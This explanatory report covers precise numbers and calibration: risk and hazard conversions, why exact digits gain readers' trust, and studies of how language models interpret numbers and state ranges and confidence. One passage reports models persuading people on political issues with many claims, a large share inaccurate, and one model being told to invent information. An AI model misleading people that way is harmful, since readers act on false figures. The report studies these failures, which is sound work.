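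Multiplying an annual risk by the number of years goes wrong in the other direction:

| Annual risk | Years | Multiplied | Cumulative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 10 | 20% | 18% |
| 5% | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 5% | 30 | 150% | 79% |

The shortcut is harmless for small risks. When the multiplied figure is x, it is too high by roughly x²/2, so an answer of 10% is off by about half a percentage point. In the last row, the shortcut gives an impossible probability, which a reader would notice, but the 50% in the row above is also wrong and looks plausible.

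The 150% is meaningful if the event can happen more than once. A house with a 5% chance of flooding each year would flood an average of 1.5 times in thirty years. The mistake is to present this average as the chance of at least one flood.

Financial growth needs a different formula, because gains build on earlier gains. An investment that grows by 20% over ten years grows by about 1.8% a year, since 1.018¹⁰ is about 1.2. Dividing 20% by ten gives 2%, which is too high. If the 20% were a ten-year risk instead, the same division would give an annual risk that is too low.

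A search of research preprints found no direct test of whether language models make these conversions correctly. The search didn't cover medical or financial journals, where such tests may exist. The clinical calculations described earlier show that models can apply a formula to the wrong inputs, but not how often a model divides when it should use the formula for annual risk.

### When the rate changes

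The conversion assumes the risk is the same every year, which is often false. The risk of most cancers rises with age, so researchers calculate the cumulative risk from the rate at each age, as *Cancer model with moving extinction threshold reproduces real cancer data* (2025) does for breast cancer. If the risks in successive years are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

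Many patterns of yearly risk can produce the same total. A risk of 0.5% a year for five years followed by 3.9% a year for another five also gives a ten-year risk of 20%. "2.2% a year" is then more than four times the true risk in the first five years and a little over half of it in the next five. Someone who used it to calculate the risk for the first five years would get 11% instead of 2.5%.

The assumption also fails when people differ in risk, even if no individual's risk changes. Suppose half of a group has a 10% risk each year and the other half has none, so the average risk in the first year is 5%. Over thirty years, 96% of the first half and nobody in the second will have the event, which is 48% of the whole group. The formula for a constant 5% risk gives 79%. This is too high because the people at high risk have the event early, and most of those left are at no risk.

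Statistical models built to predict yearly risks can also get the timing wrong. *Beyond AUC* (2026) compares image models that use mammograms to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer for each of several years. Two of them were almost equally good at ranking women by risk, with scores of 0.745 and 0.746. But they scored only 0.58 and 0.51 on whether their yearly risks put the cancers in the right order in time, where 0.5 is chance. A simple reference that gave the same answer for everyone predicted the year of diagnosis better than any of the trained models. The results come from a single dataset, but they are a good reason to distrust exact yearly risks, especially when a chatbot produces them by dividing up a ten-year risk, because it has even less information about the timing.

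### Lower hazards and lower risks

Medical studies often compare treatments by their hazards, the rates at which an event happens among people who haven't yet had it. A hazard ratio of 0.66 means the rate is 34% lower with one treatment than with the other. It doesn't mean 34% fewer people have the event, because that reduction also depends on the baseline risk and the length of the study.

If the ratio stays the same throughout and nothing else can prevent the event, a baseline risk of R becomes

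1 − (1 − R)^h

where h is the hazard ratio. Noma (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE*, works through an example with simulated patients who take one of two diabetes drugs. The hazard of death is 34% lower with the second drug. Over 60 months, 44.8% of patients on the first drug die, and the formula gives 32.5% for the second, which matches Noma's figure. The risk is therefore 12.3 percentage points lower, or 27% lower in relative terms. If only 1% of patients on the first drug had died, the same hazard ratio would have lowered the risk by about a third of a point.

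The formula fails when another event can prevent the outcome. In Noma's second example, also simulated, patients with kidney disease take one of two blood pressure drugs, and the outcome is a hospital stay for heart failure. The hazard of a hospital stay is 17% lower with the second drug. The 60-month risk would fall from 35.0% to about 30% under the formula, but it falls only to 33.0% in Noma's model.

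The difference is so small because patients who die can no longer go to hospital, and the second drug also lowers the hazard of death by 46%. More patients stay alive, so more of them have time to develop heart failure. With a constant hospital rate a and a constant death rate b, the chance of a hospital stay within t years is

a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t))

The first factor is the share of all events that are hospital stays, and the second is the chance that either event happens. Rates of 11% and 9% a year for the first drug give results close to Noma's:

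| | Hospital rate per year | Death rate per year | Chance of a hospital stay in five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First drug | 11% | 9% | 34.8% |
| Second drug, if it didn't affect deaths | 9.1% | 9% | 30.0% |
| Second drug | 9.1% | 4.9% | 32.8% |

Fewer deaths account for the difference between the last two rows. A model that reported only the hospital figures would make the second drug look barely useful, although it greatly reduces deaths.

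The 2-point difference is itself uncertain. When Noma estimated the risks from the same simulated patients using a method that relies less on modelling, the difference was 5.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.59 to 1.16, so the data are compatible with anything from a 41% lower hazard to a 16% higher one. "17% lower" and "2.0 points lower" are both calculated correctly, but a fair answer would be that the second drug may reduce hospital stays by a few percentage points over five years, or may not reduce them at all.

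## How precise numbers gain readers' trust

Someone who asks a chatbot about the second blood pressure drug will probably find "17% lower" more convincing than "a few percentage points lower, or perhaps no different", although the vaguer answer is fairer. A person who gives an exact number has often measured it or looked it up, so it is sensible to trust exact numbers from people, but a chatbot can write the same number without having done either.

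### Why exact digits suggest knowledge

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation try to cooperate, and that listeners interpret them on that assumption. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, describe Grice's four rules, or maxims:

- Quality: say only what you know to be true and accurate.
- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
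- Relation: say only what bears on the purpose of the conversation.
- Manner: be easy to understand, and no more complicated than necessary.

If a friend says that 37.4% of choirs rehearse in a church, the first maxim implies that the friend has grounds for the ".4". The other three imply that the ".4" is worth mentioning. In a pilot study, Zhang and Schwarz asked 45 people about two reports of a marathon winner's time, one of 2 hours 48 minutes and one of 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. Of these people, 82% thought the second report was more likely to mean that the runner-up finished close behind. Hundredths of a second would hardly be worth reporting if the winner had been minutes ahead.

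Listeners treat round numbers as approximate. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), reports that people usually accept "50" for a true value of 52 but can find "52" misleading for a true value of 50. Speakers also round when they don't know the exact value, to show that they are less committed to it. As a result, an exact measurement that happens to be round can be mistaken for an estimate. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) recounts that an expedition measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet but reported 29,002 so that nobody would think it had rounded.

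Linguists have put this reasoning into mathematical form. In the Rational Speech Act framework, which Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) use in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, a speaker who wants to convey a meaning m chooses the words u with a probability proportional to

P(m, given u) × e^(−C(u))

The first factor is the probability that a listener who took u literally would infer m, and C(u) is the effort of saying u. The listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer what the speaker meant, multiplying the probability that a speaker who meant m would say u by the prior probability of m.

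Suppose the true share of choirs is 39%, 40% or 41%, all equally likely, and the speaker is equally likely to want to be exact or just to give a rough idea. An exact speaker always says the true number. A speaker giving a rough idea finds all three numbers good enough, so they usually pick the one that takes the least effort. Suppose they say "40%" eight times in ten and each of the others one time in ten.

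| True share | Chance that the speaker says "40%" | Chance that the speaker says "41%" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 39% | 40% | 5% |
| 40% | 90% | 5% |
| 41% | 40% | 55% |

A listener who hears "40%" should put a probability of 53% (90/170) on exactly 40%, while one who hears "41%" should put 85% (55/65) on exactly 41%. The listener learns more from "41%" only because rough speakers seldom say it. The eight-in-ten figure is invented, and the real effect may be much weaker. Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted efforts of 1 for round numbers and 1.2 for others to people's answers about prices. With those values, the two probabilities would be 65% and 68%.

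### How often the inference is right

People tend to give more digits when they know more. In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) showed 40 people a list of 40 facts, each with a four-digit number that didn't end in zero. After a two-minute break, the participants answered questions about 20 of the facts and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers measured precision by counting the zeros at the end of each answer, so 4,000 counted as less precise than 4,130.

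Although every correct answer had four significant figures, participants rounded about half of their answers. The researchers calculated rank correlations for each participant, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. On average, precision had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy and 0.42 with stated confidence. The correlation with accuracy was weak, but it was positive for 29 of the 40 participants.

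The precision of people's answers also carried information about accuracy that their confidence ratings didn't. Among people who varied their precision, precision had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy after controlling for stated confidence. Confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with accuracy after controlling for precision. In an earlier pilot with harder questions, the correlation between precision and accuracy was 0.51.

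Seven people who always answered to the last digit did not fit this pattern. Their average error was 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues suspect that they typed arbitrary final digits when they didn't know the real ones. Seven people are too few to prove much, but a chatbot that writes decimals out of habit makes the same mistake, and readers who trust those digits will be misled.

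Ignoring the convention can also make people look more overconfident than they are. The researchers reanalyzed a study in which 123 petroleum professionals gave ranges they were 80% sure contained the true value. Only 42% of the ranges did. More than 95% of all the ranges had round endpoints, and someone who says "100 to 500" may mean something like 50 to 550. When the researchers widened each end by half of its last stated unit, 51% of the ranges contained the true value. Rounding could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent overconfidence.

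### Exact numbers in advice

Readers treat extra digits as a sign of confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014). In the first, volunteers read answers such as "21 miles" or "20.85 miles" that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, and rated the people who gave more digits as more confident. In the second, volunteers played a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants guess prices with help from the audience. They preferred advice from audience members who suggested less round numbers, such as $63 rather than $60.

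The results of *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Loschelder, 2020) favored the hypothesis that people follow advice more as it becomes more precise. The study tested 195 people and preregistered this hypothesis along with a competing one, that advice-taking would rise and then fall because very precise advice would backfire. The competing hypothesis is plausible because an adviser who prices a toaster at $63.4718 looks foolish. Advice-taking rose with precision, although the rise wasn't strong at every step.

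People who thought the advice was better also followed it more, and this perceived quality statistically accounted for the effect of precision. Loschelder points out that this doesn't prove perceived quality was the cause, because the experiment varied the digits and not how good people thought the advice was.

Other research suggests that precision doesn't always gain trust. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) cites earlier work for the view that precision makes a speaker seem expert unless it appears unwarranted. Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners may find needless precision pedantic. In earlier experiments by Zhang and Schwarz, finer units, such as "120 minutes" instead of "2 hours", stopped influencing people when the speaker seemed untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent.

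These findings are compatible with Loschelder's if readers discount precise numbers only when they can see that the precision is unjustified. They can see this when someone who glanced out of a window estimates a crowd at 12,437. It's harder to see with a figure like "37.4% of choirs", because somebody could have surveyed choirs and most readers don't know whether anyone did.

Ulmer and colleagues review research that found confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility once listeners learn of a mistake, while trust in speakers who hedge lasts longer. This effect does little to protect readers from an invented statistic about choirs, because few will ever check it.

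Giving a range doesn't necessarily make people trust an adviser less. Collins and Mandel describe experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark in which a forecaster gave an event a low probability and it then happened. Forecasters who had said "20%" or "10% to 30%" kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely". Before people learned the outcome, forecasters were about equally credible in all three formats.

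Collins and Mandel then tested both right and wrong forecasts on 258 people, using a story about a financial adviser and a stock. When the adviser gave a low probability and was wrong, "about a 20% chance" again left the adviser with more credibility than "unlikely" did. When the low forecast was right, "unlikely" left the adviser with more. The wording made no clear difference for high probabilities. So numbers aren't always more credible than words. Neither set of experiments compared a round number with a more precise one, such as "20%" with "21.3%".

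### When extra digits stop mattering

Zhang and Schwarz tested whether precision still matters when nobody chose the digits. They told 112 people the price of a DVD drive, either $30 or $29.75, and asked what the shop had paid for it. Half of the participants read that this was the price at a major retailer. The others picked three retailers from a list, and a program appeared to fetch the prices and average them. People usually start from the number they have and adjust away from it, so a smaller adjustment means the number had more influence.

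| Source of the price | Average adjustment from $30 | Average adjustment from $29.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A retailer | $8.20 | $4.70 |
| A computer program | $7.60 | $8.10 |

The extra digits nearly halved the adjustment when the price came from a retailer, but made no reliable difference when the price came from the program. This is evidence against the rival explanation that people adjust in small mental steps of cents from $29.75 and in larger steps of dollars from $30. If they did, the extra digits should have had the same effect in both cases.

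However, the experiment had only about 28 people in each group. The program also reported an average of three prices, and averages nearly always come out with odd cents. Participants may have ignored the cents for that reason rather than because the source was a computer.

The effect also depends on whether the digits are relevant. In a second experiment, 95 people read that the basketball player LeBron James, ranked fifth in the league for shooting, made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. They then guessed the percentage for the player ranked 8th or the one ranked 108th. For the player ranked 8th, guesses averaged 41.0% among people who had read 50% and 47.3% among those who had read 50.2%. For the player ranked 108th, the averages were 32.0% and 27.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

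James's percentage affected guesses about the 108th player. In a follow-up with 70 students, those who hadn't seen it guessed 42%, while those who had seen it guessed 34.0% or 32.5%, depending on whether the figure they saw was round. A tenth of a percentage point could matter when comparing players ranked close together, but it doesn't help anyone guess the percentage of a player a hundred places lower.

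### Rounded numbers and memory

Extra digits can make a number harder to use, even when they are correct. In a preregistered experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave 1,047 people three news stories with six important numbers. One group saw exact numbers, such as 41,282, and the other saw them rounded to one leading digit, such as 40,000. Both groups then tried to recall the numbers and use them in simple estimates. The researchers counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the value based on the exact numbers, which the second group had never seen.

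| | Saw exact numbers | Saw rounded numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled numbers that were right | 49% | 68% |
| Estimates that were right | 27% | 60% |

One estimate was the share of transfer applicants the University of California admitted. The exact numbers, 28,752 out of 41,282, give about 70%. Rounding them to 30,000 out of 40,000 gives 75%, which is about 8% too high, but people could do that division in their heads.

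The researchers had adjusted the numbers so that rounding never changed an answer by more than 10%. Rounding to one digit can change a number by much more, as when 1,500 becomes 2,000, so the result doesn't justify rounding every number to one digit. In a separate survey of 72 people, about 80% were happy with two or three leading digits, whatever the size of the number. They would probably have accepted "1.2 million" for the sales of musical scores instead of the calculator's 1,209,600. In another survey, which showed large numbers in full instead of using "million" or "billion", people wanted more digits as the numbers got longer.

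### Whether chatbots gain the same trust

Readers may not ignore extra digits from a chatbot, even though they seemed to ignore them from the program in the DVD experiment. That program reported a price automatically, while a chatbot writes sentences much as a person would. Ulmer and colleagues note that people tend to perceive language models as human, so readers may well apply the rules of human conversation to these models.

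The most direct evidence that precise numbers gain readers' trust comes from five studies of how consumers respond to information from AI, reported in *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021). People rated the information more highly, and were more willing to act on it, when it came in a precise format. Greater trust statistically accounted for the difference. The studies predate ChatGPT, though, and concern marketing.

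*Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used an AI tool that estimated their earnings. The researchers expected finer-grained estimates to increase trust and ranges to reduce it, but they found no significant differences, and the drivers who saw the basic version had the highest trust scores. This is only weak evidence against the idea that precise numbers increase trust, partly because drivers soon find out what they really earned, while someone who asks about choirs gets no such feedback.

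No published experiment seems to have varied only the digits in a chatbot's answer, for example by showing some people "about 40%" and others "37.4%" and comparing how many in each group believed it. Other features of an answer do change how people respond, so it would be surprising if digits had no effect. According to the review in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), citations can increase trust even when they give a claim little support, and explanations can make people rely on AI more without improving their decisions.

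If readers do carry the habit over, it will mislead them. Suppose half of the figures a reader meets come from someone who knows the answer. People who know it give an exact number 90% of the time, and people who don't do so 20% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the author of an exact number knows the answer:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

Suppose a chatbot also knows the answer half of the time, but writes a decimal in 70% of its figures whether it knows or not. The chance that it knows the answer when it writes a decimal is then (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 50%, so the decimal is no evidence that it knows. A reader who is used to people's figures would still put the chance at 82%. And if training makes models avoid round numbers, as it did in Ansari's random-number test, readers will also see fewer of the round figures that they would have taken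 as a sign of guessing.

### Persuasion with many facts

Exact figures often come with many other facts, and there is much better evidence about the effect of many facts together than about exact figures alone. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports a set of experiments in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made, mostly by having another model search the web. On a sample of claims, that model's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

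The researchers gave the models eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Strategies that led to more checkable claims generally persuaded more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The strength of this relationship is uncertain because there were only eight strategies. But training that made models more persuasive also tended to increase the number of claims they made, which supports a link between the two.

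The share of inaccurate claims also rose with the number of claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. A typical conversation would therefore have contained nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

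The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. They also found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a side effect of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply.

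The study varied information density, meaning the number of checkable claims in a conversation, not the number of decimal places. "Many choirs rehearse in churches" and "37.4% of choirs rehearse in churches" would each count as one claim, so the results can't show whether the decimal persuades anyone. They do suggest that many specific statements in a row are unlikely to put a reader off, even if a good many of them are wrong.

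### How models read round and exact numbers

Language models also read numbers, for example when they summarize a report or answer from a web page. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether three models from 2024 interpret numbers as people do. In a typical question, Daniel has bought an electric kettle and tells a friend "It cost $50". The model had to give the probability of each of 16 possible prices, including $50, $51, $52 and $53. The researchers compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study.

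People were slightly more likely to interpret a number as exact when it was sharp, like $51, than when it was round. The models had a strong tendency to interpret round numbers as the exact ones. They were also worse than people at recognizing exaggeration, such as a claim that a kettle cost $10,000.

The models weren't short of knowledge. Their expectations about what kettles, watches and laptops cost had correlations of about 0.9 with people's. When the researchers put those expectations into the Rational Speech Act formulas, the results also matched people's answers closely. The models just didn't reason that way when asked directly. Showing them one worked example of the reasoning helped:

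| Model | Correlation with people's answers | After one worked example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.37 | 0.60 |

A model that makes this mistake could add false precision to a source that had none. If a report states that 40% of choirs rehearse in a church, but the figure is only approximate, the model may use it in calculations as if it were exact. The experiment didn't test this, but it would partly explain how a rough input leads to an exact-looking result.

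Newer models still interpret numbers differently from people. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the price experiment as part of a collection of 258 psychology experiments. The average answers of 30 new participants explained 79% of the variation in the original answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers explained 39%. That is probably an improvement on the three older models, the best of which explained 28% (a correlation of 0.53), but the two tests may not be strictly comparable.

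In one question, Fred says a new laptop cost $51. People put about 19% of their probability on exactly $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $50, $500 and $1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 100% on $51 in all ten attempts, and GPT-5.2 put about 80% on it. Claude Opus 4.7 put at least 90% on it in five attempts and gave every price the same probability in the other five.

This question isn't typical, because Wu and colleagues chose it for how much the models and people disagreed. A new laptop is very unlikely to cost $51, and a careful reader would at least wonder whether Fred had left off a zero, though taking him literally isn't clearly wrong, since he may have found a bargain. The overall score combines exaggeration with rounding, so we can't tell from it whether newer models still take round numbers as more exact than sharp ones.

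## How models state ranges and confidence

A range such as "between 20% and 55%" shows how uncertain a figure is, so readers don't have to guess from its digits. But the ranges language models give are usually too narrow. In one large test, even the best of 11 models gave 90% intervals that contained the true value only 79% of the time. Models can also attach a confidence such as "95%" to an answer, and that number can be falsely precise too.

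### Scoring a range

Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, would by itself reward a model for answering every question about a percentage with "between 0% and 100%". Researchers therefore also use the interval score, which penalizes width as well as misses. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, and a true value of y, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × d

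where d is the distance from y to the nearer bound, or zero if y is inside the interval. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance costs 20 points. Suppose the true value is 75:

| 90% interval | Width | Distance outside | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 15 | 20 + 20 × 15 = 320 |
| 20 to 90 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the true value had been 50, the narrow interval would have won with a score of 20.

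With a penalty of this size, a forecaster gets the best expected interval score by reporting what it believes, which makes the score a proper scoring rule. Raising the upper bound by a small amount e always worsens the score by e points, but it also reduces the penalty by 20e points if the true value lies above the new bound. A forecaster should therefore keep raising the bound until the chance of a value above it falls to 1 in 20. By the same reasoning, the chance of a value below the lower bound should be 5%, which leaves a 90% chance that the value is inside the interval.

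The score can also penalize false precision. As a range, "37.4%" means 37.35% to 37.45%. If a chatbot gave that range as a 90% interval and the true share of choirs was 45%, it would score 0.1 + 20 × 7.55, or 151.1. "Between 20% and 55%" would score 35.

### Order-of-magnitude questions

A 99% interval should be wider than a 90% one, by 57% if errors follow a bell curve. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that small models barely made this adjustment. Their test, FermiEval, uses questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, that require only an order of magnitude, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The model gives a range for the exponent.

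On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the right exponent about 65% of the time. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For the last column, the researchers had the model answer with a single whole number instead of a range. They then read off the probabilities of the possible answers and collected the most likely ones until their probabilities added up to the requested confidence.

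| Confidence requested | Coverage of the written ranges | Coverage of ranges built from the probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

GPT-4o-mini's ranges missed the right exponent 36% of the time, and the misses were large. The scoring for a 99% interval adds a 200-point penalty for each power of ten between the range and the right answer. The model's average score was about 238, so its misses must have averaged about three powers of ten.

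The model's probabilities evidently reflected more uncertainty than the ranges it wrote. Similarly, Piskorz and colleagues could predict the spread of a model's answers from its internal activity. Ranges built from these probabilities weren't always better, though. At 90%, they improved coverage but worsened the interval score from 27.9 to 33.3, so some were too wide or missed badly.

Epstein and colleagues propose the "perception tunnel" hypothesis to explain why coverage stayed flat. They suppose that a model has inferred a distribution for the answer, but that each reply draws on only a random slice of it, containing a share β of the probability. The model treats this slice as the whole distribution and so neglects the tails. Its 99% interval then holds 99% of the slice, or 0.99 × β of the full distribution. If β is 65%, intervals requested at 90%, 95% and 99% would contain the true answer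 59%, 62% and 64% of the time, fairly close to the figures for GPT-4o-mini.

The hypothesis implies that asking for a 90% interval many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds, would correct the range. With β at 65%, the lower bounds would be spread evenly between the 3.25th and the 38.25th percentile of the full distribution. Their 5th percentile would be at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, which is the 5th percentile of the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for any β, but the proof assumes that the tunnel exists. The remedy also can't help a model whose whole distribution is in the wrong place. The flat coverage may have a simpler explanation, which is that the models write much the same range whatever percentage the prompt names.

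### Forecasts of quantities in the news

Larger models do better, but they still fall short. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about quantities such as the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. The questions came from news reports with answers dated between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search about 320,000 articles from earlier in 2025 before giving a 90% interval. The table shows eight of the results:

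| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points. This is far too small to explain the shortfall from 90%, but it makes the ranking of models with similar scores uncertain. Coverage on real forecasts could be even lower, because some of the questions may have needed little forecasting. For example, one asked for the confirmed death toll by October 2025 of an air crash that had happened in June.

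Coverage fell as the quantities grew. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000, and several models' ranges contained fewer than half of these larger values. The researchers grouped questions by the true value, so the top group includes quantities that turned out surprisingly large, which may account for part of the drop.

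Qin and Andriushchenko found that prompts asking for a 90% interval worked better than prompts that left the confidence level open. They computed the interval score on logarithms, so that a range from 1 million to 2 million counts as being as wide as one from 10 to 20. They suggest using this score as a reward in training.

| | Coverage, no level named | Coverage, 90% named | Score, no level named | Score, 90% named |
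| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 75.3% | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 73.6% | 10.7 | 7.0 |

A user who asks only for "a range" will therefore tend to get one that misses the true value more often and has no stated probability. When the researchers asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the models gave wider ranges at higher levels, unlike the models in FermiEval. But they didn't widen them enough, and the shortfall grew with the level requested.

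More reasoning usually raised coverage a little. In a version of the test that gave models background information instead of search, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% with low reasoning effort to 72.6% with high effort, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 63.1% to 65.0%. GPT-5.1's coverage peaked at 78.4% with medium effort and fell to 76.0% with high effort.

The models' ranges tended to be wider where their estimates were further off, which suggests that the ranges partly reflected how hard the questions were. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the researchers divided both the width and the error by the true value, and an unexpectedly small true value would raise both ratios.

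### Ranges calculated from data

Newer models show the same weakness when they can calculate a range with code. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave agents invented stories with matching data, for example about irrigation and soil erosion. In some tasks, the agents had to estimate the effect of one variable on another and give a 95% interval. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew the true effects.

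GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score and was correct on 96% of the tasks that had a simple right or wrong answer, but its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 46% of the time. Intervals were the weakest area for every model. In 72% of the misses, the interval was centred in about the right place but was too narrow.

One likely reason is that the usual formulas for an interval account only for the chance involved in sampling. In these tasks, the agents often had only noisy measurements of important variables, and they had to choose a statistical model. An agent that ignores the error from noisy measurements and from its choice of model will report a range that is too narrow, even if it calculates the range correctly. The 46% figure is rough because each exam had only 39 tasks with numerical answers, and not all of them asked for an interval.

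A wide range can also miss the true value if it is in the wrong place. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms would perform on 13 datasets, then ran each algorithm 100 times on each dataset. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the confidence intervals for the true averages, but they contained the true average only 15.9% of the time. Ranges drawn at random contained it 36.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model to do better, at 39.4%.

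The difference in width is less striking than it sounds, because an average of 100 runs has a very narrow confidence interval and random ranges are wide, covering a third of the scale on average. Still, the models' ranges were more than twice as wide for unfamiliar datasets as for well-known ones, yet their coverage fell from 17.7% to 11.7%. The models seem to have adjusted for having less information about the unfamiliar datasets, but not by enough.

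### Widening ranges using past errors

If a model's ranges tend to be too narrow, its errors on old questions show how much to widen new ones. Conformal adjustment does this with a mathematical guarantee. Epstein and colleagues use these steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers, and have the model give a range for each.
2. Score each range by how far the true value lies outside it. If the true value is inside, the score is minus its distance to the nearer bound.
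3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new question, subtract q from the model's lower bound and add q to its upper bound.

Suppose a model gives ranges for nine percentages, with scores of −8, −6, −5, −3, −1, 2, 4, 9 and 15. The −8 comes from a range of 30 to 50 and a true value of 42, and the 15 from a range of 40 to 60 and a true value of 75. Only five of the nine ranges contained the true value. For 90% intervals, k = 0.9 × 10 = 9, so q is the ninth score, 15. If the model answers the choir question with "between 30% and 45%", widening that range by 15 points at each end gives 15% to 60%.

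If the new question is of the same kind as the other nine, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of being the highest. Nine times in ten, the score is no more than 15 and the widened range contains the true value. The guarantee holds even if errors don't follow a bell curve and the model's own ranges are poor.

The method is less reliable with small sets of questions. Eight questions can't support a 90% interval, because k would be 9, and a 99% interval needs at least 99 questions. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the sets of questions one might have collected. The coverage from a particular set has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points with nine questions and about 1.3 points with 500.

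On FermiEval, the adjustment brought every model's coverage close to the requested level. At the 99% level, it cut GPT-4o-mini's average interval score from 238 to 109.

The guarantee requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A correction learned from questions about choirs may fail on questions about oil prices, and one learned from last year's model may fail on this year's. Time-series forecasts often violate this condition because the future can differ from the past. *TEMPER* (2026), which describes a forecasting program rather than a chatbot, reports that 90% intervals covered 54.2% of outcomes before conformal adjustment and 83.3% after. There were only 24 outcomes, so the remaining shortfall could be due to chance.

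Another forecasting study, *pyconformal* (2026), examined software that by default adjusts its ranges using only two past errors. Even if all errors are exchangeable, the next error will exceed the larger of those two one time in three, which is too often for a 90% interval. The software's ranges were mostly narrow and missed often, though occasionally one was very wide after a large error. Using all the errors known at the time of each forecast fixed the problem.

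Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies on average across all questions, not to each type of question. Suppose three quarters of the questions concern small quantities and the rest large ones. An adjusted model could cover 97% of the small quantities and only 69% of the large ones, and still reach 90% overall. Adding the same q to every range also makes little sense if some answers are percentages and others are in the millions. Working with logarithms, as FermiEval in effect does by using exponents, avoids that problem.

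### Confidence as a number

Instead of a range, a model may give a single answer with a confidence rating. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of the questions where it did.

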